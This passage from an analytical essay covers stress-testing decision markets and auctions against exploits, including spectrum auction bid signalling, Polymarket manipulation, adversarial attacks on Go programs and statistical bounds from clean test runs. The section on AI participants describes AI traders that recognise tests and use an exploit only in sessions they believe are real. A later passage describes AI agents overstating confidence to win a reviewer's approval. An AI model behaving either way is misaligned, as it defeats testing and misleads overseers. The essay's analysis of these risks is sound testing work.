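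The storage charge needed to deter early buying depends on what the other agents do. In a made-up example, a component costs $60 on the first day and $100 later, and the average component is stored for half the game. Early buying becomes unprofitable only if storage costs more than $40 per component, which is equivalent to 133% of the purchase price for a full game. But if the other agents all buy early and supplies later run short, the later price might rise to $150. The full-game charge would then have to exceed 300%, which would also penalise manufacturers for holding ordinary stock. A tester who chose the charge by simulating only one early buyer would set it too low.

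This kind of analysis can save a designer from repeatedly adjusting the wrong rule. The tournament's organisers needed a different kind of repair.

The tournament was itself a useful test because the teams had good reason to look for profitable strategies. But Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman point out in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* that it produces results for only one path through the possible combinations of strategies. Simulation can produce results for the others. But Vorobeychik and colleagues started with a problem that everyone had already seen, so their success doesn't show that the same method would have revealed first-day buying before the tournament began.

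### Six predictions about penny prices

In March 2001, the Nasdaq stock exchange began to reduce its price steps from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent. A team at the consulting firm BiosGroup had built an agent-based model to predict the effects. *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes the model, in which investors receive noisy information about a stock's value and dealers quote prices. Some agents follow fixed strategies, while others learn by trial and error because the team wanted to find strategies that real traders hadn't discovered yet.

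Nasdaq gave the team unusually good data, with records that identified the dealer in each trade, so they could reconstruct individual dealers' strategies. The designer of a new decision market has no such trading records.

| Prediction before the change | What Outkin reports afterwards | How demanding the prediction was |
|---|---|---|
| Prices will reflect information less well | Strong but indirect support | Fairly demanding |
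| Trading volume will rise, possibly by 15% to 600% | No figure | Almost any rise would fit |
| Investors may not benefit overall | Some types of investor didn't | Compatible with many outcomes |
| Dealers will switch strategies abruptly | Clear support | Similar switches had followed a smaller price step in 1997 |
| Price quotes may cluster more | Considerable clustering | Modest |
| Parasitic strategies may become more effective | More traders stepping ahead of customers' orders | The most useful warning of a specific exploit |

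A parasitic trader profits from other people's waiting orders. Suppose a customer has a standing order to buy 10,000 shares at $20. The trader buys 10,000 shares first by offering one price step more. If the price rises, she makes a profit. If it starts to fall, she can sell to the customer at $20 and lose only one step per share. She risks $625 if the step is a sixteenth of a dollar, but only $100 if it is a cent.

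Outkin considers the predictions a success, but he helped make them and build the model. Later independent research supports part of the warning. *Tick Size, Trading Strategies and Market Quality* (Werner, Rindi and colleagues, 2022) found that smaller price steps make undercutting easier and worsen the market for thinly traded stocks. For heavily traded stocks, they narrow the gap between buying and selling prices but reduce volume. A general forecast of higher volume therefore misses an important difference between stocks.

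Nasdaq went ahead with penny prices. That decision may still have been right, because a rule that makes one exploit cheaper can also lower costs for other traders. The model's forecasts would have been more useful for the decision if they had included an estimate of how much harm to expect.

### Testing the first spectrum auctions

In 1994, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning licences to use radio frequencies. It sells many licences at once, and bidding on all of them stays open until a round passes with no new bids.

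Plott (1997), in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, describes how experimenters tested broad rules while the FCC was still deciding which to adopt, helped develop the auction software, and used their laboratory experience to help manage the first auctions. Some of the experiments in Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1997), *The Results of Some Tests of Mechanism Designs*, formed part of a 1994 report to the FCC. Robin Hanson designed some of the settings for them.

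Testing was more closely involved in the launch in this case than in any other in this section. It is harder to judge how much the testing improved the results, because nobody ran the same auctions without it and Plott was one of the experimenters. Ledyard and colleagues themselves saw a "huge gap" between theory, evidence and practice in complex auction design.

### Messages in the last three digits

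From August 1996 to January 1997, the FCC auctioned 1,479 licences in 493 numbered markets. Bidders could enter any whole number of dollars above a minimum, and after each round everyone could see who had bid what. Cramton and Schwartz's *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (1999) found that some companies seemed to use the last three digits of their bids to send messages.

For example, USWest and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest also bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that USWest was retaliating for its bids in Rochester. McLeod bid again for both Rochester and Waterloo, so USWest bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's licences, in Marshalltown. McLeod had to bid $71,000 more than before to retake Waterloo and Marshalltown.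 It then stopped bidding for Rochester, which USWest won for $1,059,000.

Bidders can gain from dividing licences even without sending messages. Suppose two identical licences are each worth $60m to each of two bidders. If both bidders try to win both licences, the price of each rises to $60m and neither bidder makes a profit. If each settles for one at the start, they pay almost nothing. When the licences differ, the bidders also have to agree on who gets which, and the coded bids helped them do that.

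Only six of the 153 bidders regularly used codes or retaliatory bids, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. On two of the three frequency blocks, these six paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34.

It is uncertain how much money the FCC lost. Cramton and Schwartz found that prices were not appreciably lower on the licences that companies won after signalling. Companies may have signalled mostly where competition was unusually strong, which would hide any effect on prices. The threat of retaliation may also have lowered prices on licences where nobody needed to carry it out. Cramton and Schwartz stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that they make no claims about any company's intentions.

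### Why laboratory subjects were unlikely to show it

Laboratory bids usually have too few digits to include a message without greatly changing the amount. In the Medicare experiment, bids ran from 50 to 1,050, so a three-digit message would have taken up almost the whole bid. In USWest's bid of $313,378, the message was the last three digits, 378, which changed the amount by about 0.1%.

Retaliation also puts the bidder's own money at risk. USWest could have ended up buying the Waterloo licence if McLeod hadn't responded. A company may accept that risk because it has other licences to protect and expects to meet the same rivals in later auctions. Students who bid for 90 minutes and never meet again gain little from a reputation for retaliating. They also don't have months to study the rules and don't know which markets each rival wants most.

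Two experimental economists, Porter and Smith, dispute that laboratories missed the problem. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* reports their view that the retaliation and signalling that surprised the FCC "had been observed many times in laboratory experiments". If they are right, the main failure was in applying what experimenters already knew. But experimenters could have seen bidders signal in general without noticing that the FCC's bidding form left three digits free for signalling.

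In 1997, the FCC moved to fine one bidder, Mercury PCS, $650,000 for using coded bids. It later made bidders choose from a short list of preset increases, which made codes much harder to send. But bidders can still retaliate without a code. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, cites a count of 31 retaliatory bids among about 16,000 in a later auction, compared with 37 among nearly 19,000 in the 1996–97 auction, 23 of which used codes. Both rates are about one in 500. The auctions differed in other ways, but there is no sign in these figures that the preset increases reduced retaliation.

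Testers could make such signals more likely to appear by using bids of realistic size, showing who made each bid and running several auctions with the same people. They should also check which details of a bid or trade participants can change at almost no cost. In the supplier market, a trader who believes that B has a 0.45 chance could report 0.4507 to send the number 7. With b = $1,000, this would cost her about a tenth of a cent on average. Rounding forecasts to the nearest 0.01 would remove most of the spare digits, though the size and timing of trades could still carry messages.

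### The published record

| Case | When the test took place | Main finding | Designers' response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare auction | After the first bids, before the prices took effect | Insincere bids and severe shortages | Kept the rules for the expansion; changed the price rule in Round 2021 | Prices fell by about 45% and quantity by 4% to 11% |
| Ji's alternative auctions | After launch | Nearly the same savings without a shortage | CMS adopted other price rules | No field test of these designs on the same products |
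| Supply-chain tournament | After the problem appeared | No reasonable storage cost was likely to stop early buying | Had already changed several rules | Early buying had continued despite the changes |
| Nasdaq price steps | Before launch | Six predictions, including more parasitic trading | Went ahead with the change | Broad support, by the modeller's own account |
| First spectrum auctions | Before and during launch | Evidence on possible rules and help with software | Used the experiments in designing and running the auctions | Bidders in later auctions sent coded messages |

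These cases can't show what share of exploits testing catches. In most of the successes, the testers already knew which problem to look for. Critics had publicly attacked the Medicare auction before the experiment, and one of them, Peter Cramton, brought it to the experimenters' attention. Vorobeychik and colleagues studied behaviour that had already appeared in the tournament. The Nasdaq forecast of more parasitic trading comes closest to an early warning of an exploit, but it included no estimate of the damage.

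The published record probably also over-represents tests that caught flaws. A test that finds a serious flaw usually makes a more interesting paper than one that finds nothing. If a mechanism fails after passing its tests, neither the tester nor the operator has much reason to publicise the earlier result. Suppose testers examine 50 flawed mechanisms and find the flaw in 20. If they publish 80% of these successes but only 10% of their failures, readers will see 16 successes and 3 failures and conclude that tests catch 84% of flaws, when the true figure is 40%.

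Some successful tests also go unpublished, because an operator can quietly fix a flaw before launch. But a missed exploit may leave even less evidence. Cramton and Schwartz began their study while advising the US Department of Justice, and they could analyse every bid because the FCC had released them. If a company keeps the records of its private decision market secret, outsiders may never learn that someone exploited the market. Operators could make the published record more reliable by registering each test and its predictions before launch, then publishing the results whatever they are.

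## Why new strategies escape testing

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that her mechanism contains a serious exploit of a kind nobody has seen before, and the mechanism then passes all its tests. If the tests catch nine in ten such exploits, the chance that one is present falls to 9%. If they catch two in ten, it falls only to 44%. Planting exploits to see how many the tests catch can't show which detection rate is closer to the truth, because somebody had to think of those exploits first. Several arguments suggest the lower rate, but each has a serious reply.

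### A test explores only the moves it models

Manipulators of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract moved its settlement price by trading Bitcoin. A simulation of only the contract's order book would not have shown this, however long it ran, because the simulated traders couldn't have bought Bitcoin. Leaving Bitcoin out might have seemed reasonable because much less money was traded on the contract. In the median five-minute window, about 105,000 one-dollar contracts changed hands on Polymarket, compared with $3.15m of Bitcoin trading on Binance.

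In the latest version of their paper, Dai and colleagues estimate that manipulators took far more than the $1.28m reported in early press coverage. They treat about 1,600 windows as manipulated because net order flow in the last ten seconds was unusually large. In those windows, 821 of roughly 243,000 wallets (blockchain accounts) made $8.2m, and retail traders lost $7.6m. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a late push ran against it.

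Suppose a trader pays $500 for 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if an outcome with a 5% chance occurs. If she raises that chance to 34%, her contracts are worth $3,400 on average, so she comes out ahead on average if raising it costs her less than $2,900.

The profit figure is less certain than the overturned outcomes. Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by their profits, so some of them may only have been lucky. Another 921 wallets, picked by the same rule, made $7.4m from manipulated windows in the 79 days before Polymarket began averaging the settlement price, and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Luck alone would also produce a large drop. Stronger evidence of manipulation is that, after the change, late pushes against the favoured side no longer won more often than usual. Hedging is unlikely to explain the pushes, because a nearly decided contract leaves almost nothing to hedge.

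Four months before the five-minute contract, Polymarket had launched a fifteen-minute contract with the same settlement rule. Late order flow rose by only about 7% at the longer contract's closes, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and Dai and colleagues found no detectable effect on the price. An operator who treated the longer contract as a live trial would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

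This move had precedents. Kumar and Seppi analysed the manipulation of cash settlements in 1992, and US law already requires listed contracts to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". A tester who traced the payment back to its source would probably have thought of the move, and could then have added a Bitcoin market to the simulation. Precedents don't help testers anticipate a move that nobody has described.

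### A failed search may be a weak one

The history of computer Go is an unusually clear example of searches for weaknesses that gave false reassurance. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by creating positions where KataGo blunders badly, typically over a group of stones that forms a ring. Human experts can learn this method and use it without a computer.

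Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. New attackers beat all of them.

| Defence | Against earlier attackers | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practising positions from the known attack | Never lost to the original attacker | One version lost 91% of games to a new kind of attack |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Beat all previous attackers | Lost 81% to an attacker trained separately, with under 5% of the defender's computing |
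| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker | Lost 78% |

During the nine rounds, three versions of the defended program looked stronger because the attackers trained against them did rather badly. The final attacker beat those versions too. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. Anyone who had stopped testing at one of those rounds would have overestimated the defence because the search for attacks was weak.

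As of October 2026, no published Go program seems to withstand newly trained attackers. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports a related weakness in programs that learned poker-like and other games through self-play. The attacker removes some of the program's available moves. In one family of simplified poker games, choosing those moves carefully was 2.2 times as effective as removing them at random when the game had 50 states, and the ratio rose to 4.8 as the game grew to 5,531 states. Random trials would therefore have understated the danger most in the largest game.

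How far the Go results apply to a forecast-based mechanism is debatable. KataGo's weakness lies in what the program learned, not in the rules of Go. A scoring rule is not learned, and a proof can exclude whole classes of exploit. Chen and colleagues' proof does this for forecasters with no stake in the decision. The Go results apply most directly where AI systems trade in the market or judge its outcomes. Weak searches for exploits are a more general problem, though, as Wang and Pfeiffer's learning agents mostly stayed honest in a market where lying was known to be profitable.

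### Testers and designers share assumptions

If a designer has a 30% chance of overlooking an exploit and an independent tester has the same chance, the chance that both overlook it is 9%. That rises to about 20% if their oversights have a correlation of 0.5, and to 30% if they make exactly the same assumptions, because the tester then misses every exploit the designer misses.

Research on manipulation shows how several kinds of test can leave the same assumption untested. As Dai and colleagues recount, a manipulator in a 2009 model by Hanson and Oprea can make prices more accurate, because her false trades increase the rewards for informed trading. Laboratory traders learned to discount manipulators' orders, and historical attempts to manipulate real markets had only brief effects. All three kinds of evidence concerned manipulators who attack the price of a bet on something they can't control,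 so they are weak evidence about contracts whose holders can change the result.

Testers can also all look for the wrong signs of trouble. In Dai and colleagues' model, other Bitcoin traders know that a late order may come from a manipulator with no information, so they can safely offer to trade more. This makes the market more liquid but its price less informative. Binance had more orders on offer around the closest finishes, and a monitor who treated liquidity as a sign of a healthy market would have recorded an improvement.

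Outsiders with different training can reduce this problem, which is one argument for bounties. The tester can also list the mechanism's assumptions and run the simulation with each one reversed. An assumption like "traders can't influence the outcome" is easy to reverse once listed. Assumptions that nobody has noticed making are much harder to list. The FCC, for example, assumed without noticing it that bidders wouldn't use the last three digits of a bid to send messages.

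### Participants change after launch

Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket grew from under $5bn in September 2025 to about $24bn in April 2026. Meanwhile, the duration of contracts on asset prices fell from a day to five minutes, and these contracts spread from cryptocurrencies to gold, silver and stock indexes. A test in September 2025 would have involved smaller potential winnings and fewer people with a reason to study the rules.

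Small changes in conditions can greatly alter incentives. The lie by B's agent in the supplier market loses money on small contracts but can make money on slightly larger ones, and forecasters who start meeting every week have more reason to keep an agreement to collude.

The people who find an exploit may also be rare. The 821 wallets are about one in 300 of those that traded the contract. If a trial had recruited 100 wallets at random from all those that traded, it would have had a 71% chance of including none of the 821. With 430, the number of forecasters in Optimism's trial, the chance would still have been 23%. The operator would have needed almost 900 for a 95% chance of including at least one, and its owner might not have bothered to manipulate anything at trial stakes.

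An operator can treat a clean test result as temporary, keep stakes near the level she tested, and test again before raising them. This works for stakes because she sets them, but she can't cap participants' skill and may never learn about their private agreements.

### AI participants may recognise a test

Several of the stronger language models that Saxena and colleagues tested in 2026 recognised the market experiment they were in, or its main finding. That doesn't show that recognition changed their behaviour, but such a change could hide an exploit from testers. Suppose an AI trader uses an exploit in 20% of the sessions it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will use the exploit in 2% of test sessions, and there is a 13% chance that the exploit won't appear in 100 test sessions. If it recognises 99%, that chance rises to 82%.

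A test can also overstate how often agents will attack, because an agent that thinks the money is fake may attack more freely than it would in a live market. To measure either effect, the tester can plant an exploit and run matched sessions with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names or suspiciously round numbers. If agents used the exploit more often in one version than the other, that would show that the signs affect their behaviour. No difference would be harder to interpret, because the agents may have recognised both versions as tests.

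Recognition is a smaller problem for exploits in the payment rule itself. The lie in the supplier market earns $135 whether or not a particular agent is willing to tell it, and a search program can calculate that gain without any agent choosing to lie. Recognition matters most when the tester wants to know how often AI traders will lie, collude or tamper with records.

### Flaws found by argument

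Theorists found several of the central flaws of decision markets without running a simulation. Othman and Sandholm proved that always taking the leading option can reward dishonesty. The five proposer attacks in *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* also came from reasoning about the rules.

Hanson recalls on Overcoming Bias that he discussed decision selection bias, the effect that raised the price of the trick coin, in a talk in October 1999. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* later made much the same point with an invented version of the 2016 US presidential election, in which a futarchy chooses wrongly. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* uses vitamin D. People with high levels of it also tend to be richer, thinner and more active, so a bet that someone will die should cost less if it counts only when her vitamin D level is high, even if the vitamin does nothing. The coin market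 in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* was a later test of one of these arguments.

In those examples, something outside the market links the decision to the outcome. Rasmont, a critic of futarchy, argues that traders can create the link themselves. Suppose that national welfare will be 100 in good times and 80 in bad, and that the two are equally likely. Someone proposes a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would lower welfare by 1 either way. Traders believe that the market approves this sort of extravagance 60% of the time in good times and 40% in bad. They should then forecast

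welfare if approved = 0.6·100 + 0.4·80 − 1 = 91

welfare if rejected = 0.4·100 + 0.6·80 = 88

and the market favours the bull by 3 points. A trader who priced only the bull's own effect would lose money. The same reasoning can sink a useful bailout, because approving one suggests that a crisis is coming.

Rasmont thinks such beliefs can last because they let traders tie up less money. If approval tends to coincide with a good economy, a trader with bad news about the economy can put all her money into the market conditional on rejection. Without that link, she would have to trade in both markets and tie up money in the one the operator will void.

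The weakest step is the choice of 60% and 40%, which Rasmont assumes rather than derives from how people trade. If the bull always led by 3 points, the market would approve it in good times and bad, and traders would learn nothing about the economy from its approval. Defenders of futarchy add that the decision depends only on prices, so traders who have seen the final prices can't learn anything more from it. Rasmont answers that final prices may not contain everything traders know, especially when information is scattered, in which case each trader still learns something from the decision. The remaining disagreement is about how much information the final prices leave out.

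Hanson's replies to earlier versions of the criticism are mostly about timing. The bias arises only when traders set a price, new information appears, and somebody then makes the decision. He would let insiders trade and would announce each decision just before making it, so that little information can arrive in between. *Decision Selection Bias*, another post on his blog, also suggests rejecting about 5% of successful proposals at random.

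Random rejection on that scale barely helps in the bull example, where it reduces the lead from 3 points to about 2.8. If the operator instead settled some decisions by coin flip, she would have to flip for three-quarters of them to eliminate the lead. Neither calculation includes the scaled payments of Chen and colleagues. Suppose the operator draws the decision at random, approving with probability 0.6 in good times and 0.4 in bad, and divides each payment by the probability of the decision drawn. Good and bad times then count equally, and the fair forecasts are 89 with the bull and 90 without it. Rasmont's conclusion that no payment formula can reward causal forecasts and still let anyone act on them is therefore too strong. Scaled payments still have their usual drawbacks of volatile payments and some deliberately bad decisions.

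Rasmont also criticizes a version in which officials usually follow the prices but bets count only in the 1% of cases that a coin flip decides. Suppose officials choose the leading contractor in 80% of the other cases. A contractor who props up its own price wins the contract through that lead 79% of the time and risks its trading money only 0.5% of the time, so it could stake about 158 times the value of the contract and still break even. Honest traders would have to lock up similar sums for an equally small chance of being paid. One proposed remedy, apparently untried, is to let them post lottery tickets as collateral. A ticket that pays $1 only if the bet counts should cost about half a cent.

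### What a simulation would have needed

Wang and Pfeiffer's urn simulation could not have revealed the bronze bull problem, because nothing in it affects welfare under both options. A suitable simulation would need an economy that can do well or badly regardless of the decision, and traders with private information about that economy. The operator would have to void bets on the rejected option, and traders would need enough rounds to learn what approval usually signals.

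The tester would then rerun each round with the same random draws, once with the bull built and once without it. The comparison would show that building it causes a loss of 1, where the market had predicted a gain of 3. She should also start some runs with traders who already believe that approval signals good times, and others with traders who believe the opposite, because a self-fulfilling belief might never arise if all the traders start out neutral.

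Probably no one would build this simulation without already suspecting the problem. But it could show whether the link between approval and good times persists once traders adapt to it, a question the argument leaves open. Hanson writes in *Decision Selection Bias* that theory can go only so far here, and that he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

### Raising the cost of attack

Testing can be worthwhile even if it misses some flaws. A mechanism can be safe enough to use if testing removes the cheap exploits and makes the rest cost more to find and use than they earn.

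The Go experiments give this view some support. The original attacker beat the undefended KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. After the nine rounds of defensive training, an attacker that had never trained against the intermediate versions won only 4% at that setting, even after 1,401 GPU-days of training. The defence was much less effective against the attacker that had trained through all nine rounds, which won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Polymarket's repair has held up better so far. Dai and colleagues looked for manipulators spreading their Bitcoin trades over the 60-second averaging period and found no sign of it.

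The cost of finding an exploit deters agents less when they can use the exploit more often. Suppose an exploit in the supplier market costs $50,000 to discover and earns $135 per purchase. An agent who sells to one buyer needs 371 purchases to recover the money, and the buyer may never make that many. If a thousand buyers adopt the same rules, one purchase by each would cover the cost almost three times over. Polymarket opens a new five-minute Bitcoin contract 288 times a day, and estimated profits are about $5,100 per manipulated window. Copying an exploit can also take far less work than finding it, as human experts showed when they beat KataGo by hand. A buyer with unusual rules and a few decisions a year can therefore rely on discovery costs for protection much more than a platform that runs one standard contract around the clock.

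## Judging the results, repairing the mechanism and deciding on use

### What clean runs can bound

Suppose a tester generates 300 attackers independently, runs each against the supplier market, and finds that none gains more than the tolerated $50. Other attackers of the same kind could still succeed. If a share p of them would succeed, the chance of seeing 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. In general, n runs with no successful attack give a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit this formula to Hanley and recommend it to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of operations. They apply it when n is above 30. With ten runs, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

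The runs have to be independent. Running 30 attackers ten times each also gives 300 runs, but if success depends mainly on the attacker's strategy, the effective sample size is 30 and the bound is about 10%.

The bound covers only attackers like those in the sample, and it doesn't limit how many decisions go wrong. If 1% of traders could find an exploit, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 traders finds it, and that trader can then use it on every purchase.

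Upper bounds can also mislead when they are used in further calculations. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several of them compounds the pessimism. For example, if each of the 300 runs could have revealed any of five kinds of exploit, the bound for all five together is still 1%, but adding five separate bounds gives 5%. Comparing bounds can also favor the wrong design, because 3,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.1% and 300 give 1%, even if the design with fewer runs is safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all available information to estimate the risk, because it is "better to be candid than conservative".

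### Estimating what nobody has found

Suppose one red team finds 12 exploits and another, working separately, finds 10, including six that the first team also found. Together they have found 16. The second team found half of the first team's exploits, so it may have found about half of all the exploits. This suggests a total of 12 × 10/6 = 20, with four still to find. Frederick Lincoln described this method in 1930 for estimating the size of animal populations. The estimate is rough with such small numbers. It would be 24 if the teams had five exploits in common, and 17 if they had seven.

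The estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy exploits. Suppose there are 10 easy exploits that each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 12 and they share 8.4, which gives an estimate of about 17 when the true number is 40. Exploits that neither team could find don't affect the estimate. But if the operator tells one team to study the wording and the other to study settlement, few of their finds will overlap and the estimate may be far too high.

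When a search program keeps finding exploits, the tester can estimate the chance that the next profitable result will be a new exploit by dividing the number of exploits seen only once by the total number of profitable results. If 200 profitable results come from 14 different exploits, six of which appeared only once, the chance is about 6/200, or 3%. Dividing by the 14 exploits instead would wrongly give 43%.

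This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed and I. J. Good published in 1953. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to software testing by treating program behaviours as species and test inputs as captured animals. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n, so with 200 results the typical error is at most about seven percentage points, a bound that is large compared with an estimate of 3%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) presents an estimator with less bias.

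The method assumes that the search keeps sampling in the same way. An evolutionary search doesn't, because it copies its best finds. An exploit that it has seen once therefore soon appears again, which makes the estimate too low. Böhme's forecasts for a search program that adapts were mostly accurate, with eight out of 11 within one percentage point. But one find can lead to many others, and a forecast can then be far too low. In one case, Böhme forecast that five more minutes would raise code coverage from 70.5% to 71.7%, but it rose to 83.3%.

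Böhme also points out that such estimates hold only for inputs the program can generate. If the simulator doesn't generate bribes, the 3% doesn't account for them.

### What each repair costs

| Repair | Main cost | New incentive it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Block one strategy | May also block honest trades | Making a similar trade just outside the ban |
| Change the payment rule | Needs a new measure that honest forecasts can predict | Manipulating the new measure |
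| Randomize some decisions | Deliberately bad choices; volatile payments | Predicting or rigging the draw |
| Cap stakes | Weaker rewards for information | Opening false accounts; waiting for the cap to rise |
| Settle later or on an average | Ties up traders' money; delays results | Performing well only while someone is measuring |
| Add human review | Delay and staff time | Exaggerating confidence; influencing the reviewer |

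Blocking a strategy is the quickest repair and usually the weakest, as many of the SocioHack patches showed. It makes most sense when the exploit relies on a programming error, such as rounding in the trader's favour, and the block corrects that error.

A new payment rule can instead remove the incentive to steer the decision. Under the proxy rule that Wang and Pfeiffer proposed in 2023, the buyer in the supplier market could inspect a sample order from one supplier, pay traders for predicting her findings, and then always choose the better supplier. If she has no information of her own, she can give one adviser a share of her profit and have the traders predict the adviser's information. The adviser must then not trade or collude with the traders, but this arrangement creates an incentive to leak that information.

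With randomization, somebody has to bear the larger payments. The honest trader who lowers B from 0.6 to 0.2 with b = $1,000 can lose $10,986 under the scoring rule. In *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), traders instead buy contracts that pay $1 divided by the probability with which the chosen option was drawn. She would pay $1,099 for 1,792 contracts on B failing, and that is the most she could lose. Her average profit is still $335, but she collects only when the buyer draws B and B fails, which happens 8% of the time.

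The buyer then owes her $17,918, and no fixed deposit can guarantee such payouts, because traders can keep buying. The contracts also increase the reward for rigging the draw. If B has a 0.1 probability of being drawn, a pair of contracts covering both outcomes for B costs $1 and pays $10 when the buyer draws B.

Caps on stakes are simpler. Smart and colleagues note that the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt typically limited each trader to between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars per market. But a cap also restrains honest traders. If nobody may risk more than $5,000, the honest trader in the supplier market can lower B only to 0.36, not 0.2.

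The best evidence that a repair worked comes from Polymarket's switch to an averaged settlement price, after which the profits from manipulated windows almost disappeared. Dai and colleagues examined windows in which a late push ran against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning. That side lost 27% of the time before the switch and 2.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 2.0% in ordinary windows. Press coverage of the research a few weeks before the switch may have scared off some manipulators, but that wouldn't explain why the remaining pushes stopped working.

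The supplier market has no price to average, but the buyer could delay settlement until she inspects the goods a week after delivery, so that an empty box would not count as a delivery. If she measures only the first delivery, a supplier could still neglect later ones.

Human review can encourage an AI agent to exaggerate its confidence, which is a problem review is supposed to solve. Suppose the reviewer's chance of approving an action equals the agent's reported confidence, and the agent weights approval one-fifth as much as accuracy. Under a squared penalty for inaccuracy, the agent does best to overstate its confidence by 0.1. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* proves that the number of cases needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many cases. Scaled payments can't remove this incentive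 when the agent's reward comes from doing the task itself. Using separate systems to forecast and act can remove it if the forecaster gains nothing from approval.

### Regression tests and held-back exploits

After every repair, the tester should rerun all the exploits she has found. She saves each one as a program, along with its starting forecasts, random draws and expected payments. These regression tests should also include honest trades, because otherwise a repair that rejects every trade would pass. She should also start new searches from the old exploits, since a ban that blocks a saved exploit's report may leave a slightly different report profitable.

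Regression tests can't show whether a repair works against exploits the repairers haven't seen. To test that, a tester who isn't one of the repairers has to hold back a separate set of exploits and tell the repairers only how many still work. Variants of one exploit should all go into the same set, or the repairers will have seen the held-back exploits in another form. If the repairers learn the details of a held-back exploit, it moves to the regression tests and the tester needs a new one.

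Suppose the repairers see only the lie by B's agents, with true chances of 0.7 and 0.2, and restrict the market to contracts on which an agent earns at most $150. The lie still costs $265 but now brings one agent $120, or two agents $240 together, so it loses money and the repair passes the regression test.

The repair fails a held-back test in which the suppliers' true chances of on-time delivery are closer together, at 0.5 and 0.4. The cap made one lie unprofitable, but agents still have a reason to lie. Reporting both chances as near 0.45 now costs only about $10, and one agent gains $110. The chance of on-time delivery falls by 0.08, four times the tolerated loss.

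A better repair bans trading by anyone who gains from the choice of supplier. The buyer then no longer needs a high b to deter agents and can cut it to $100, which reduces the colluding forecasters' certain profit from $174 to $17. However, the market gathers less information, because the honest trader who corrects B's forecast now earns $33 instead of $335, and the agents, who may know the suppliers best, can't trade.

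Testers still need to search for new exploits even when every saved and held-back exploit fails. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends fixed tests for comparing systems but new searches for finding new failures. A search after a repair may reveal flaws that attackers missed because other flaws distracted them. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), one language model found 91% of the security flaws in C programs that had one flaw each, but only 39% in programs that had nine. That model is now old and the flaws were in code, but a tester who plants one exploit per copy of the market could also overestimate the share of exploits she would find in a market with many.

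### Setting limits by the possible loss

The operator should set limits according to what she could lose, because even thousands of clean runs don't make an unforeseen exploit any cheaper. A simple rule is

number of open decisions ≤ loss the operator can bear/worst loss per decision

where a decision stays open until she knows its result. Suppose the supplier market's buyer can bear a loss of $15,000. In the original version, a late delivery costs her $5,000. If trading starts from forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6, the market itself could also have to pay out up to $12,040, because it multiplies payments by ten when the buyer draws the trailing supplier. The worst total is $17,040, so she can't afford even one purchase.

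In the repaired version, with b = $100, the largest payout is $1,204. If she also restricts the market to purchases where a late delivery costs at most $1,500, the worst total per purchase is $2,704, and she can have five purchases open at once. Early losses reduce that number because they come out of the same $15,000. To limit the market's influence as well, she can use it only to choose between suppliers she has already vetted.

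Before raising these limits, the buyer should recalculate the profit from every known exploit at the new stakes and check that she can bear the new worst case. A run of good deliveries isn't enough reason to raise them, because an attacker may be waiting for larger contracts.

The person whose budget would bear the loss should approve the market's use. The tester signs only to confirm that the evidence is complete, and the designer shouldn't be able to overrule either of them. The approval should name the exact version of the rules and code, and lapse if either changes or if traders start using a new AI model. The record behind it should include:

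- the attackers, their moves and budgets, and how much searching each method did;
- every exploit found, with its gain, its decision loss and whether someone else could reproduce it;
- recall on planted exploits by type, and how many reported exploits turned out to be false;
- unresolved cases, refused attacks and moves that the simulator couldn't make.

Once the market is live, a trade by someone with a stake in the choice, payments that don't add up, an altered delivery record and a draw that the buyer overrides are among the events that should suspend it immediately. Poor results are harder to interpret. Suppose the chance of on-time delivery is 0.65 under honest trading and 0.25 under attack. Suspending the market after four late deliveries out of five would stop a market with honest trading 5% of the time and detect the attack 63% of the time. Waiting for seven out of ten would reduce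 false alarms to 3% and detect 78% of attacks, but expose twice as many purchases. The limit on open purchases has to protect the buyer while she waits for this evidence.

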